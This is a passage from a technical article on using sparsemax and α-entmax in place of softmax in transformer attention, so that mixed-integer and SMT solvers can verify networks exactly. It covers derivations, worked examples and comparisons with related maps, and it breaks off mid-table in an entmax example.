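# Sparsemax and entmax attention for exact neural network verification

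## Attention weights and what exact verification asks of them

Sparsemax and α-entmax are functions that turn a list of real numbers into weights, which are non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Either can replace softmax, the function that does this in most transformers, the family of neural networks behind current language models. Softmax gives every entry a weight above zero, while sparsemax and α-entmax (for α above 1) can give an entry a weight of exactly zero. Sparsemax is also piecewise linear, meaning that it consists of finitely many affine pieces, each on a region with flat faces. This matters to neural network verification, the branch of formal methods that tries to prove mathematical statements about what a trained network can output. The solvers behind the strongest of these proofs can handle affine pieces exactly, but not the exponentials in softmax.

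### From scores to weights

A transformer represents each element of its input (a word fragment, a patch of an image, a time step) as a vector, and attention is the step in which each position draws on the others. In the version that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced, the network multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it takes the dot product of i's query with the key of every position j and divides by the square root of d, the length of the query and key vectors. The results are the attention scores:

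$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large. If the components of a query and a key were independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push softmax into regions where its gradient nearly vanishes, which slows training.

Softmax then turns the scores for position i into attention weights, and the new vector for position i is the average of the value vectors under those weights:

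$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{z_{im}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j p_{ij}\, v_j$$

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering the last score to −10 reduces its weight to roughly 0.000004, but no finite score makes it exactly zero.

With n positions, the scores form an n-by-n table, and softmax normalises each row separately. A transformer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. The encoder of Vaswani and colleagues had six layers of eight heads, so a sentence of 20 tokens requires 6 × 8 × 20 = 960 normalisations, each over 20 scores. Sparsemax and entmax replace only this row-wise step.

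Many classifiers also apply a softmax to their final outputs. This softmax preserves the order of its inputs, so a verifier that only needs to determine which class scores highest can skip it and compare the raw outputs. The softmax inside attention can't be skipped, because the sizes of the weights affect all later computations.

### Local robustness as a yes-or-no question

Proving that a network is correct requires first defining correctness. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that this is nearly impossible for an image classifier, because anyone who could define mathematically which pictures show a dog would have little need for the network. Other properties are easy to state, and local robustness dominates the literature. A network that assigns an input x to class c is locally robust at x, for a radius ε, if it also assigns every input within distance ε of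 x to class c.

If distance means the largest change to any single coordinate, the permitted inputs x′ form a box described by two linear inequalities per coordinate. A counterexample is an x′ in that box for which some other class scores higher than c. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) treats the network as robust at x exactly when no x′ satisfies both the constraint that x′ lies in the box and the constraint that some other class scores higher than c at x′. A related problem is to find the smallest distance at which a counterexample appears.

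*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) calls a verification algorithm sound if its answers are always correct and complete if it always terminates. In practice, "complete verification" means both, so given enough time the method either proves the property or returns a counterexample. Incomplete methods also give only correct proofs, but they may return no verdict. They work with a set that contains every output the network can produce from the box, usually along with some it cannot. If none of the outputs in this set fall in another class, the network is robust on the box. Otherwise, the method cannot tell whether the offending outputs are real or artefacts of the approximation.

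Tjeng and colleagues' complete verifier settled every test image for one classifier of handwritten digits. At ε = 0.1 (with pixel values from 0 to 1), it found a counterexample for 4.38% of the images and proved robustness for all the others. An incomplete method would normally leave an unknown number of images undecided. A complete verifier can also leave images undecided if it runs out of time, but running it longer can always settle more of them.

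### One ReLU as linear constraints

The standard complete methods use a general-purpose solver. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is an optimisation problem in which all constraints are linear and some variables must be integers, often just 0 or 1. Allowing quadratic constraints as well makes it a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program (MIQCP). An SMT solver decides whether any assignment of values satisfies a set of logical formulas over, for example, real arithmetic.

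Matrix multiplications and additions with fixed weights are linear already. The difficulty lies in the non-linear functions between them, most commonly the ReLU, y = max(h, 0), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose that h is known to lie between a lower bound l < 0 and an upper bound u > 0. Tjeng and colleagues use one binary variable a and four inequalities:

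$$y \ge h, \quad y \ge 0, \quad y \le h - l(1-a), \quad y \le u\,a, \quad a \in \{0,1\}$$

When a = 1, the third inequality becomes y ≤ h. Together with y ≥ h, this forces y = h, and y ≥ 0 then restricts this case to non-negative h. The fourth becomes y ≤ u, which holds anyway. When a = 0, the fourth inequality forces y = 0, the first then requires h ≤ 0, and the third becomes y ≤ h − l, which holds because y = 0 and h is never below l. The binary variable therefore switches the third and fourth constraints on and off, and the constants −l and u are large enough that the inactive one has no effect. These are called big-M constraints, after the letter traditionally used for the large constant.

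The solver first lets each binary a take any value from 0 to 1, solves the resulting linear program, and branches on individual binaries where the answer is too loose, so it need not try every combination. The looseness depends on the constants l and u. With l = −2 and u = 3, the relaxed constraints at h = 0 allow any y up to 1.2, where the true value is 0. With l = −200 and u = 300, they allow any y up to 120. Loose but valid bounds therefore keep the encoding correct but can make solving it impractically slow. When Tjeng and colleagues computed bounds for one digit classifier over all valid images instead of just the box around the test image, the mean time per image rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds, not counting the initial hour spent on bounds that every image could share. Good bounds also remove binaries, because a ReLU with l ≥ 0 is always the identity and one with u ≤ 0 is always zero,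 and neither needs a binary. A large share of the units fell into those two cases, which is one reason their verifier could handle networks of more than 100,000 ReLUs.

According to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), the big-M encoding is compact, with one binary variable and a constant number of inequalities per neuron, but it ignores the shape of the region from which h comes. In an example from *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018), h = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 on the unit square, and the big-M relaxation admits y = 0.25 at the corner (1, 0), where the tightest convex relaxation admits only y = 0.

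An SMT solver can take the ReLU more directly, as the disjunction (h ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (h > 0 and y = h). Bollig shows that joining such formulas layer by layer translates a whole ReLU network into a formula of linear real arithmetic whose size is polynomial in the size of the network. Deciding whether such formulas have a solution is NP-complete, because ReLU networks can themselves encode hard problems. For example, ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5 is zero only when r is 0 or 1, so a small network can force its inputs to be Boolean, and a verification query can then encode any Boolean satisfiability problem. Complete verification is therefore slow in the worst case with any solver.

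An encoding is exact when, for every pair (x′, y), some choice of the auxiliary variables satisfies the constraints if and only if y is the network's output at x′. Infeasibility is then a proof, and a feasible point is a genuine counterexample. This equivalence holds in real arithmetic, but in practice the network rounds its numbers, and so do most solvers.

### Why the exponential has no such encoding

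Fixing the integer variables of a MILP leaves a list of linear inequalities. Their solutions form a polyhedron, a convex set with flat faces, and projecting those solutions onto the variables of interest gives another polyhedron. A MILP therefore describes a union of polyhedra, one for each choice of the integers. Lubin, Zadik and Vielma (2016) credit Jeroslow and Lowe with early work on exactly which sets can be described this way, and extend the question from polyhedra to other convex sets in *Mixed-integer convex representability*.

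Softmax over two scores, t and 0, gives the first a weight of eᵗ/(eᵗ + 1), which is the sigmoid function. No part of the sigmoid curve is straight, so a convex set contained in the curve can have only one point. A MILP's feasible set is convex once its integer variables are fixed, and there are at most countably many ways to fix them. A MILP whose solutions all lie on the curve therefore covers at most countably many of its points, so it cannot represent softmax exactly over any interval of t, however many binary variables it has. The same limit applies to longer lists of scores, because each weight is a shifted sigmoid of its own score when the other scores are fixed. Quadratic constraints also fail, because they can describe only algebraic curves and the sigmoid does not coincide with an algebraic curve on any interval.

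The description by polyhedra also explains why the ReLU encoding needs finite bounds. Zadik, Lubin and Vielma (2021), in *Shapes and recession cones in mixed-integer convex representability*, add that the polyhedra in a MILP's union must all share the same recession cone, the set of directions in which one can travel forever without leaving the polyhedron. Over the whole real line, the ReLU's graph is two rays that point in different directions, so binary variables and linear constraints cannot capture it. Restricting the input to the interval from l to u turns both rays into segments, which have no infinite direction and so meet the condition.

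SMT solvers are not limited to linear constraints, so the argument from polyhedra does not settle their case. For them, the obstacle is an open problem in logic. Tarski showed that the theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication is decidable, meaning that some algorithm answers every question in it. Whether the theory remains decidable when the exponential function is added has been an open question since the 1950s. Isac and colleagues proved that deciding verification queries for networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU is equivalent to this problem. Their theorem does not cover softmax attention, but softmax queries are easy to write in the theory with the exponential function. They would therefore be decidable if that theory is, but at present nobody can guarantee a procedure for them that always finishes.

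Engineers can live with a small error, and allowing one in principle removes the difference in difficulty between verifying sigmoid and ReLU networks. Isac and colleagues note that computing the range of outputs up to a tolerance ε is NP-complete for both. However, a verifier that allows this error can't decide inputs whose margin is smaller than the error, and keeping the error small in a deep network takes careful accounting.

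Most current transformer verifiers accept such errors in exchange for speed. They enclose each non-linear step between a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound. On an interval, for example, the exponential lies above any of its tangents and below the chord between the endpoints. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how each layer's bounds, written in terms of the previous layer, are substituted backwards until they depend only on the input. The result is sound but incomplete, and each step adds some slack. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) is recent work on reducing the slack that comes from softmax.

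The alternative is to change the network. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) replaces softmax in the attention layers with sparsemax, which maps the scores to the nearest point of the probability simplex, the set of all possible weight vectors. Sparsemax is piecewise linear, so it can be encoded with binary variables like a ReLU, though it needs more of them. Attention still multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so the result is an MIQCP rather than a MILP, and the paper presents it as an interim solution. A proof about a sparsemax transformer does not carry over to a softmax transformer, even one with identical learned matrices, so the method is useful only to someone willing to train and deploy the sparsemax model.

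## Sparsemax: the nearest point on the probability simplex

Take one row of the attention table and write its scores as z = (z₁, …, z_K), one for each of K positions. The weights computed from them must form a point of the probability simplex, which is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) for two positions and a triangle for three. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, defined sparsemax as the point of the simplex Δ that lies nearest to z in Euclidean distance:

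$$\text{sparsemax}(z) = \arg\min_{p \in \Delta} \|p - z\|^2$$

A vector already on the simplex is its own nearest point, so sparsemax leaves it unchanged. For other vectors, the nearest point often lies on the boundary of the simplex, where at least one weight is zero. Martins and Astudillo wanted weights that pick out a few labels or words, and their work did not involve verification. The projection is older than sparsemax. Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang (2013) note in *Projection onto the probability simplex* that papers from 1984 and 1990 had already solved a more general version of the problem.

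### From the definition to a formula

The squared distance is strictly convex, so there is exactly one nearest point. To find it, minimise half the squared distance and attach a multiplier to each constraint: τ to the condition that the weights sum to 1, and μᵢ to each condition pᵢ ≥ 0. The optimality conditions (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions) are then

$$p_i - z_i + \tau - \mu_i = 0, \quad p_i \ge 0, \quad \mu_i \ge 0, \quad \mu_i p_i = 0, \quad \sum_i p_i = 1$$

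The problem is convex and its constraints are linear, so a vector p satisfies these conditions for some τ and μ exactly when it is the nearest point. Because μᵢpᵢ = 0, each position has two possible cases. If pᵢ is positive, then μᵢ is zero and the first equation gives pᵢ = zᵢ − τ. If pᵢ is zero, the first equation gives μᵢ = τ − zᵢ, which cannot be negative, so zᵢ ≤ τ. One formula covers both cases:

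$$p_i = \max(z_i - \tau,\, 0)$$

The multiplier τ is therefore a threshold. Sparsemax subtracts τ from every score above it and gives all other positions zero weight. The positions with positive weight form the support, S.

Exactly one threshold t makes the weights max(zᵢ − t, 0) sum to 1. The sum is continuous in t, is at least 1 when t is the largest score minus 1, and falls strictly as t rises until it reaches zero at the largest score. Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang describe this geometrically as marking the scores on a number line and sliding them all by the same amount until the points to the right of zero sum to 1.

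Adding up pᵢ = zᵢ − τ over the support and setting the result to 1 gives the threshold explicitly:

$$\tau = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} z_i - 1}{|S|}$$

Once the support is known, the rest is arithmetic.

### Finding the support by sorting

A position belongs to the support if its score exceeds τ. Since the total above falls as t rises, this happens exactly when the total, evaluated at t equal to that position's score, is less than 1. The algorithm in Martins and Astudillo's paper applies this test from the highest score downwards:

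1. Sort the scores so that z₍₁₎ ≥ z₍₂₎ ≥ … ≥ z₍K₎.
2. For each k, add up the first k sorted scores and check whether 1 + k·z₍k₎ is greater than this sum.
3. Keep the largest k that passes. The support consists of the k highest-scoring positions.
4. Set τ to the sum of those k scores, minus 1, divided by k.
5. Return pᵢ = max(zᵢ − τ, 0) for every position, in the original order.

The check in step 2 is the same test rearranged, because the sum minus k·z₍k₎ is the total amount by which the higher scores exceed z₍k₎. This amount never decreases as k increases, so once one score fails, all lower scores fail too and the algorithm can stop.

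Take z = (1.2, 0.8, 0.3, −0.5), which is already in order.

| k | z₍k₎ | Sum of first k | 1 + k·z₍k₎ | Passes | (Sum − 1)/k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | yes | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.6 | yes | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 1.9 | no | 0.43 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 1.8 | −1.0 | no | 0.20 |

The largest k that passes is 2, so τ = 0.5 and the weights are (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0). With k = 1, the threshold would be 0.2 and the first weight would be 1, but the second score is also above 0.2, so the weights would sum to more than 1. The squared distance from z to (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) is 0.84. Softmax maps the same scores to about (0.44, 0.30, 0.18, 0.08), which is also on the simplex but farther from z, at a squared distance of 1.18.

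Sorting K scores takes on the order of K log K steps. Martins and Astudillo point to algorithms that run in time linear in K, but they warn that sorting and selection seem less suited to graphics processors than softmax.

### One affine piece for each support

Fix a support S. The threshold is then a sum of scores, minus 1, divided by a constant, so it is an affine function of the scores. So is every weight: for i in S,

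$$p_i = z_i - \frac{\sum_{j \in S} z_j - 1}{|S|}$$

and for every other position the weight is 0. Write τ_S for the threshold that this S would give. The score vectors whose support is S are exactly those with zᵢ > τ_S for each i in S and zⱼ ≤ τ_S for each j outside it. These are K linear inequalities, so they cut out a convex region with flat faces, and sparsemax is affine on that region. There are finitely many possible supports, which proves that sparsemax is piecewise linear.

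In the worked example, S = {1, 2} and τ_S = (z₁ + z₂ − 1)/2. The inequalities for positions 1 and 2 reduce to |z₁ − z₂| < 1, and the other two require z₃ and z₄ to be at most τ_S. Everywhere in this region, p₁ = (1 + z₁ − z₂)/2 and p₂ = (1 + z₂ − z₁)/2. The third and fourth scores do not affect the weights unless one of them exceeds τ_S.

The weights sum to 1, so the support cannot be empty, and K positions allow at most 2^K − 1 supports. Every nonempty set S of positions occurs as a support, because giving the positions in S a score of 1 and all others a score of −1 produces a weight of 1/|S| on each position in S. Small changes to these scores do not change the support, so a row of 20 scores has 1,048,575 regions. Computing sparsemax for one score vector does not require checking them all, because the support always consists of the highest-scoring positions, which leaves only 20 candidates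 after sorting. A verifier, however, has to consider a set of score vectors whose rankings can differ.

The same argument works for projections onto any set with flat faces. In *A projected descent method for minimization of weakly semismooth functions*, Maleknia and Soleimani-damaneh (2026) prove that projection onto a polyhedron is piecewise linear, with one affine piece for each active set, and that each piece applies on a convex region. The active set is the set of inequality constraints that hold with equality at the projected point. On the simplex, these constraints correspond to the positions with zero weight. The proof relies on the squared Euclidean distance, whose derivative is linear, so the optimality conditions become linear equations once the active set is known.

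The threshold can also be written without mentioning the support. For any non-empty set T of positions, the sum of zᵢ − τ over T is at most the sum of max(zᵢ − τ, 0) over all positions, which is 1. Rearranging this gives a lower bound on τ, and the bound is exact when T is the support. Hence

$$\tau = \max_{T \neq \emptyset} \frac{\sum_{i \in T} z_i - 1}{|T|}$$

For example, the largest entry in the last column of the worked table, 0.50, is the true threshold. A maximum of finitely many affine functions is continuous, convex and piecewise linear, so τ is too.

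### Two positions, three positions and the one-hot margin

Adding the same constant to every score raises τ by that constant and leaves the weights unchanged. Softmax has this property too. With two positions, the weights therefore depend only on the difference t = z₁ − z₂:

$$p_1 = \begin{cases} 0 & t \le -1 \\ (t+1)/2 & -1 < t < 1 \\ 1 & t \ge 1 \end{cases}$$

```
 p1
1.00 |                        * * * * *
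0.75 |                    *
0.50 |                *
0.25 |            *
0.00 |* * * * *
     +---------------------------------
     -2      -1       0       1       2    t
```

Martins and Astudillo call this the hard version of the sigmoid. Two-position softmax gives the ordinary sigmoid, which equals 0.12, 0.27, 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88 at t = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The two curves have a similar shape, but sparsemax has three straight pieces, one for each of its 2² − 1 = 3 supports, and reaches 0 and 1 at finite t.

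With three positions there are seven regions. They are easiest to picture after adding the same constant to each score so that the scores sum to 1, which leaves the weights unchanged and puts the scores in the same plane as the triangular simplex. Inside the triangle, all three weights are positive and sparsemax returns the shifted scores unchanged. A strip as wide as the edge is long extends outwards indefinitely from each edge. Sparsemax moves every point in this strip straight back to the edge, so two weights are positive and the third is zero. A 120-degree wedge lies beyond each corner, between neighbouring strips. Sparsemax moves every point in this wedge to the corner, so one position gets all the weight. In terms of the original scores, the strip for positions 1 and 2 contains the vectors for which |z₁ − z₂| < 1 and z₃ ≤ (z₁ + z₂ − 1)/2. The wedges widen with distance from the triangle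 but the strips do not, so most large score vectors land on a corner.

For any number of positions, sparsemax returns a one-hot output, which is a corner of the simplex, exactly when the highest score exceeds the second highest by at least 1. An output with weight 1 at position i and 0 elsewhere requires a threshold of zᵢ − 1 and no other score above it. The worked vector has a gap of only 0.4 between its top two scores, so its output is not one-hot and has two positive weights. Multiplying the vector by 2.5 gives (3, 2, 0.75, −1.25), whose gap is 1 and whose output is (1, 0, 0, 0). If one position's score stays at least 1 above all the others throughout a verifier's score box, the weights are constant over that box.

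### The Jacobian and the Lipschitz constant

The Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives ∂pᵢ/∂zⱼ. Differentiating the affine formula inside a region gives

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} 1 - 1/|S| & i = j \in S \\ -1/|S| & i \ne j, \ \ i, j \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The right-hand side depends on the scores only through the support. At the worked vector, the Jacobian has 0.5 at entries (1,1) and (2,2), −0.5 at (1,2) and (2,1), and zeros elsewhere, and it is constant throughout the region where the support is {1, 2}. The softmax Jacobian has entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on the diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ off it, so it varies with the weights.

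Multiplying the sparsemax Jacobian by a vector subtracts the vector's average over the support S from each entry in S and sets all other entries to zero. Once the weights are known, this takes time proportional to |S|, which Martins and Astudillo see as an advantage for training when K is large and few positions have positive weight.

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax* (Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues, 2018) proves from the Jacobian that this constant is 1 for sparsemax in Euclidean distance. Subtracting an average is a projection, so the Jacobian's eigenvalues can only be 0 or 1. The eigenvalue 1 occurs wherever the support has at least two positions, because raising one supported score and lowering another by the same small amount changes their outputs by that amount.

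That sparsemax can't stretch distances also follows directly from its being a projection. Let p and p′ be the nearest points to z and z′. Because p is the nearest point of a convex set, the direction from p to z never makes an acute angle with the direction from p to any other point of the set, so (p′ − p)·(z − p) ≤ 0. Swapping the roles of the two points gives (p − p′)·(z′ − p′) ≤ 0. Adding the inequalities and rearranging gives

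$$\|p' - p\|^2 \le (p' - p) \cdot (z' - z) \le \|p' - p\|\,\|z' - z\|$$

and dividing by ‖p′ − p‖ leaves ‖p′ − p‖ ≤ ‖z′ − z‖.

Softmax is less steep than sparsemax. Nair (2025) proves in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that its smallest valid Lipschitz constant is 1/2, although Laha and colleagues list 1 for softmax too, a value common in the literature. With two positions, the steepest slope is 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1/2 for the hard sigmoid.

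Nair's constant for softmax holds for every ℓp norm, but the constant for sparsemax depends on the norm. In the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change in any single coordinate, it is the largest sum of absolute values along a row of the Jacobian. On a support of size k, this sum is 2(k − 1)/k for each non-zero row, so the constant is 1.9 for 20 positions. Local robustness and score boxes limit the change in each coordinate separately, so the ℓ∞ constant is the relevant one for them, and sparsemax's is almost four times that of softmax. For example, with sparsemax, if four scores are equal and the first rises by δ while the other three fall by δ, the first weight rises from 0.25 to 0.25 + 1.5δ, for δ up to 0.5.

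### Why nothing jumps when the support changes

A support can gain or lose positions as the scores vary, and each change switches sparsemax to a different affine formula. At the moment of the switch the formulas agree. Suppose position j is outside the support S and its score rises until it equals τ_S. Adding j to the support changes the threshold to

$$\tau_{S \cup \{j\}} = \frac{|S|\,\tau_S + z_j}{|S| + 1}$$

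which is an average of τ_S and zⱼ, with τ_S counted |S| times. When zⱼ = τ_S, the average is τ_S, so the threshold is unchanged. The new position enters with weight zⱼ − τ_S = 0, so every other weight is unchanged too.

If the third score in the worked vector rises from 0.3 while the others stay fixed, the weights stay at (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) until it reaches 0.5. At 0.5, the threshold for positions 1 and 2, (2.0 − 1)/2, and the threshold for positions 1, 2 and 3, (2.5 − 1)/3, both equal 0.5. At 0.6 the weights are about (0.667, 0.267, 0.067, 0). The slope of the first weight with respect to the third score changes suddenly at 0.5, from 0 to −1/3.

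Sparsemax therefore has no Jacobian on the boundaries between regions. Those boundaries have zero volume, so a training run will rarely land exactly on one. Martins and Astudillo note that when it does, any limit of the Jacobians at nearby points, or any weighted average of such limits, can be used instead. *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention* (2017) derives differentiability almost everywhere from the Lipschitz property alone, using Rademacher's theorem.

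For verification, it matters more that neighbouring affine formulas agree on their shared boundary than that sparsemax has no derivative there. Solvers work with non-strict inequalities, so an encoding has to include each boundary in both neighbouring regions. Maleknia and Soleimani-damaneh prove that each affine formula also holds on the boundary of its region. Neighbouring pieces can therefore share a boundary in a mixed-integer encoding, and the solver gets the same weights there whichever piece it picks.

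### Maps that resemble sparsemax

Several other maps also produce zeros or straight pieces. The table applies them to z = (1.2, 0.8, 0.3, −0.5), with softmax for comparison.

| Map | Weights | Continuous | Affine pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax | (0.70, 0.30, 0, 0) | yes | yes |
| Softmax | (0.44, 0.30, 0.18, 0.08) | yes | no |
| Argmax | (1, 0, 0, 0) | no, jumps at ties | yes, all constant |
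| Top-2 softmax | (0.60, 0.40, 0, 0) | no, jumps at ties | no |
| Positive parts divided by their sum | (0.52, 0.35, 0.13, 0) | yes, but undefined if no score is positive | no |
| Positive parts divided by K | (0.30, 0.20, 0.075, 0) | yes | yes, but the weights sum to 0.575 |

Argmax gives all the weight to the highest score. *SparseMAP* (2018) writes argmax, softmax and sparsemax as maximisations over the simplex. Argmax maximises the weighted average of the scores, z·p. Softmax maximises z·p plus the entropy of p, and sparsemax maximises z·p minus half the squared length of p, which is equivalent to minimising the distance from p to z. Using a Tsallis entropy as the extra term gives entmax. The extra terms in softmax and sparsemax both favour spreading the weight. Without such a term, a tiny change in the scores can move all the weight from one position to another. If the second score in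 the worked vector rises from 0.8 to 1.21, it overtakes the first, and argmax switches from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0, 0). Sparsemax gives (0.495, 0.505, 0, 0) for the same scores, and at an exact tie it gives both positions 0.5.

Top-k softmax applies softmax to the k highest scores and gives the rest zero weight. *Reconciling the Discrete-Continuous Divide* (2021) lists it beside sparsemax as a way to obtain weights of zero. With k = 2 it has the same support as sparsemax on the worked vector, but k is fixed in advance, whereas the size of sparsemax's support depends on the scores. A small change in the scores can also make the top-k softmax weights jump. When the third score is 0.79, top-2 softmax gives (0.60, 0.40, 0, 0). At 0.81 the third score exceeds the second, and the weights become (0.60, 0, 0.40, 0). The sparsemax weights change only from about (0.603, 0.203, 0.193, 0) to (0.597,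 0.197, 0.207, 0).

Researchers have studied this jump mostly in mixture-of-experts models, which send each input to a few of many subnetworks. *DSelect-k* (2021) notes that the top-k gate is discontinuous and so has no gradient at some inputs. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) locates the discontinuities where the k-th and (k+1)-th scores tie. *ReMoE* (2024) attributes the jump to the cut-off at the k-th largest value, where an entry can drop from a sizeable weight to zero, and replaces the top-k gate with a ReLU, whose cut-off at zero removes the jump. Sparsemax also avoids the jump, even though its threshold moves with the scores, because a weight shrinks to zero before sparsemax drops the position.

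Jumps also complicate exact verification. Linear constraints with finitely many binary variables describe a closed set, which contains all its limit points. At a tie, such an encoding of argmax must therefore allow both one-hot outputs, though the network's code selects only one. The solver could then return a counterexample that the network never produces. Top-k softmax has the same problem and still uses exponentials.

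Dividing the positive parts of the scores by their sum gives weights that sum to 1, as sparsemax does, but sparsemax subtracts a threshold τ before taking the positive parts and doesn't divide. For scores (t, 1) with t > 0, division gives the first position a weight of t/(t + 1), which no MILP can encode exactly because it is a curve. Adding the same constant to every score can also change the output. Adding 1 to every entry of the worked vector changes the result from (0.52, 0.35, 0.13, 0) to about (0.38, 0.31, 0.22, 0.09), and subtracting 0.5 changes it to (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0). That last result is the sparsemax output because τ is 0.5 for this vector, and after subtracting τ the positive parts already sum to 1, so the division has no effect.

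Division is also unstable near zero. Scores of (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) produce opposite one-hot weights, and this remains true however small the 0.01 becomes, so no Lipschitz constant exists. Laha and colleagues attribute this to scale invariance, meaning that multiplying all scores by a positive constant leaves the weights unchanged. They conclude that any map with this property is not Lipschitz and is undefined when all scores are zero. They still see an argument for scale invariance, because sparsemax gives (0, 1) both for scores of (0, 1) and for scores of (100, 101). They argue that the second pair should receive nearly equal weights because its scores are nearly equal in relative terms.

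*Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers* (2023) studies a variant that divides the positive part of each score by the number of positions instead of by the sum of the positive parts. For a fixed number of positions the divisor is constant, so the map is piecewise linear and needs one ReLU per score, with no threshold to compute. But the weights do not sum to 1, so the output of attention is no longer an average of the value vectors. On the worked vector they sum to 0.575, and if no score is positive they are all zero.

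## Entmax: the family between softmax and sparsemax

Softmax and sparsemax both maximise z·p plus a term that spreads the weight, and they differ only in that term. In *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019) replaced it with an entropy controlled by a single parameter, α. This gives a continuous family of maps, α-entmax, with softmax at α = 1 and sparsemax at α = 2. They wanted a map for translation and word-inflection models that produces exact zeros but is smoother than sparsemax. The smoothness comes from curvature, so most members of the family lack the linear pieces that make sparsemax convenient for exact solvers.

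### Definition and closed form

The entropy is one that Constantino Tsallis proposed in 1988. For α ≠ 1,

$$H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)} \sum_j \left(p_j - p_j^{\alpha}\right), \qquad \alpha\text{-entmax}(z) = \arg\max_{p \in \Delta}\; z \cdot p + H_\alpha(p)$$

At α = 2 the entropy equals ½ − ½‖p‖² on the simplex. The constant does not affect the maximiser, so the result is sparsemax. As α approaches 1, the sum and its denominator both go to zero, and by l'Hôpital's rule their ratio tends to the Shannon entropy, which is the term in softmax. As α goes to infinity, the entropy vanishes, leaving the argmax objective.

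The derivation of the weights follows the one for sparsemax. On the simplex the pⱼ sum to 1, so only the powers pⱼ^α matter. With a multiplier λ for the sum and μᵢ for each condition pᵢ ≥ 0, the optimality conditions are

$$\frac{p_i^{\alpha-1}}{\alpha-1} - z_i + \lambda - \mu_i = 0, \qquad \mu_i \ge 0, \qquad \mu_i p_i = 0$$

If pᵢ is positive, μᵢ is zero and pᵢ^(α−1) = (α − 1)(zᵢ − λ). If pᵢ is zero and α > 1, the first term disappears and zᵢ can be at most λ. Writing τ = (α − 1)λ and [x]₊ for max(x, 0) covers both cases:

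$$p_i = \left[(\alpha-1)z_i - \tau\right]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

For α = 1.5 this becomes pᵢ = [zᵢ/2 − τ]₊². Papers scale τ differently. For example, *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction* (2026), which uses 1.5-entmax in every layer of an image model, defines pᵢ as [(zᵢ − τ)/2]₊², so its τ is twice as large.

Softmax (α = 1) never produces a zero weight because the slope of the Shannon entropy becomes infinite as a weight approaches zero, so a tiny weight always improves the objective. For α > 1 the slope at zero is finite, and a low enough score gets a weight of exactly zero. The output is one-hot when the highest score z₁ exceeds the second highest by at least 1/(α − 1), because then τ = (α − 1)z₁ − 1 and no other scaled score (α − 1)zⱼ exceeds τ. This margin is 1 for sparsemax, 2 for 1.5-entmax and infinite for softmax.

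### Computing the threshold

Write xᵢ = (α − 1)zᵢ and m for the largest xᵢ. As with sparsemax, the total of the weights falls as the threshold rises and equals 1 at exactly one threshold. That threshold lies between m − 1 and m − K^(1−α). At the lower value the top position alone contributes 1, so the total is at least 1. At the upper value no position contributes more than 1/K, so the total is at most 1. Peters and colleagues use these two values to start a bisection that works for any α above 1:

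1. Take the midpoint of the current interval as a trial threshold and add up the weights it gives.
2. If the total is below 1, make the midpoint the new upper end, and otherwise the new lower end.
3. Repeat a fixed number of times.
4. Divide the weights by their total, so that they sum to 1.

Twenty bisection steps shrink an initial interval of width 0.5 to less than a millionth, but the threshold is still not exact. Peters and colleagues note that for some inputs an exact answer needs arbitrarily many steps. A network that uses bisection therefore computes a close approximation of α-entmax, whereas a proof about the ideal map concerns the limit of infinitely many steps. *AdaSplash-2* (Gonçalves, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) uses a histogram of the scores to start closer to the answer, and typically needs only one or two refinements on a GPU.

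For α = 1.5 there is an exact method. Suppose that the support consists of the k highest-scoring positions. Their weights (xᵢ − τ)² must sum to 1. If M is the mean of those k values of xᵢ and S is the sum of their squared deviations from M, the condition is S + k(M − τ)² = 1, so

$$\tau = M - \sqrt{\frac{1-S}{k}}$$

The other root, with a plus sign, would put τ at or above the mean, but τ must lie below every xᵢ in the support. The algorithm sorts the scores, computes τ for k = 1, 2 and so on, and stops when τ falls between the k-th and the (k+1)-th value. For z = (1.2, 0.8, 0.3, −0.5), the halved scores are (0.6, 0.4, 0.15, −0.25).

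| k | M | S | τ | Next value | τ at or above it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0 | −0.400 | 0.40 | no |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.020 | −0.200 | 0.15 | no |
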